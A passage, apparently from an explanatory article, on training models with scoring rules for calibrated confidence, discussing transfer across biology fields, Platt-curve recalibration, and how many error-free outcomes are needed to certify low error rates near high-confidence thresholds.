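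Training on a scoring rule has a similar weakness. Igoe and colleagues trained a version of their model on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration from training on all three, but essentially none of the improvement in resolution. Every field had equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, which probably helped the calibration carry over. Igoe's team fitted their Platt curves within each field, so the study doesn't show whether a curve would have transferred as well as the training did.

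### How much the choice of rule still matters

The choice of weights matters much less to anyone who can correct the model's stated confidence using recent outcomes from the same kind of question. Most of the Beta(8,8) model's disadvantage in the comparison by Turtel and colleagues seems to come from poor calibration, so a fitted curve should remove much of it. A rising curve would not change the five models' AUROCs, but these differed by no more than the AUROCs from repeat runs of a single rule.

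The choice matters more near 0 and 1, where the five models differed most and where a curve is hardest to fit. The publisher who prints only answers with confidence above 95% would need 59 accepted answers with no errors to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%. For an error rate below 1%, the number rises to 299. With Shen's calibration sets of 200 questions, no model could be certified to keep its error rate below 10% on either test. A developer who expects users to act at such thresholds but can't collect that many outcomes has good reason to choose a training rule that puts substantial weight near 0 and 1.
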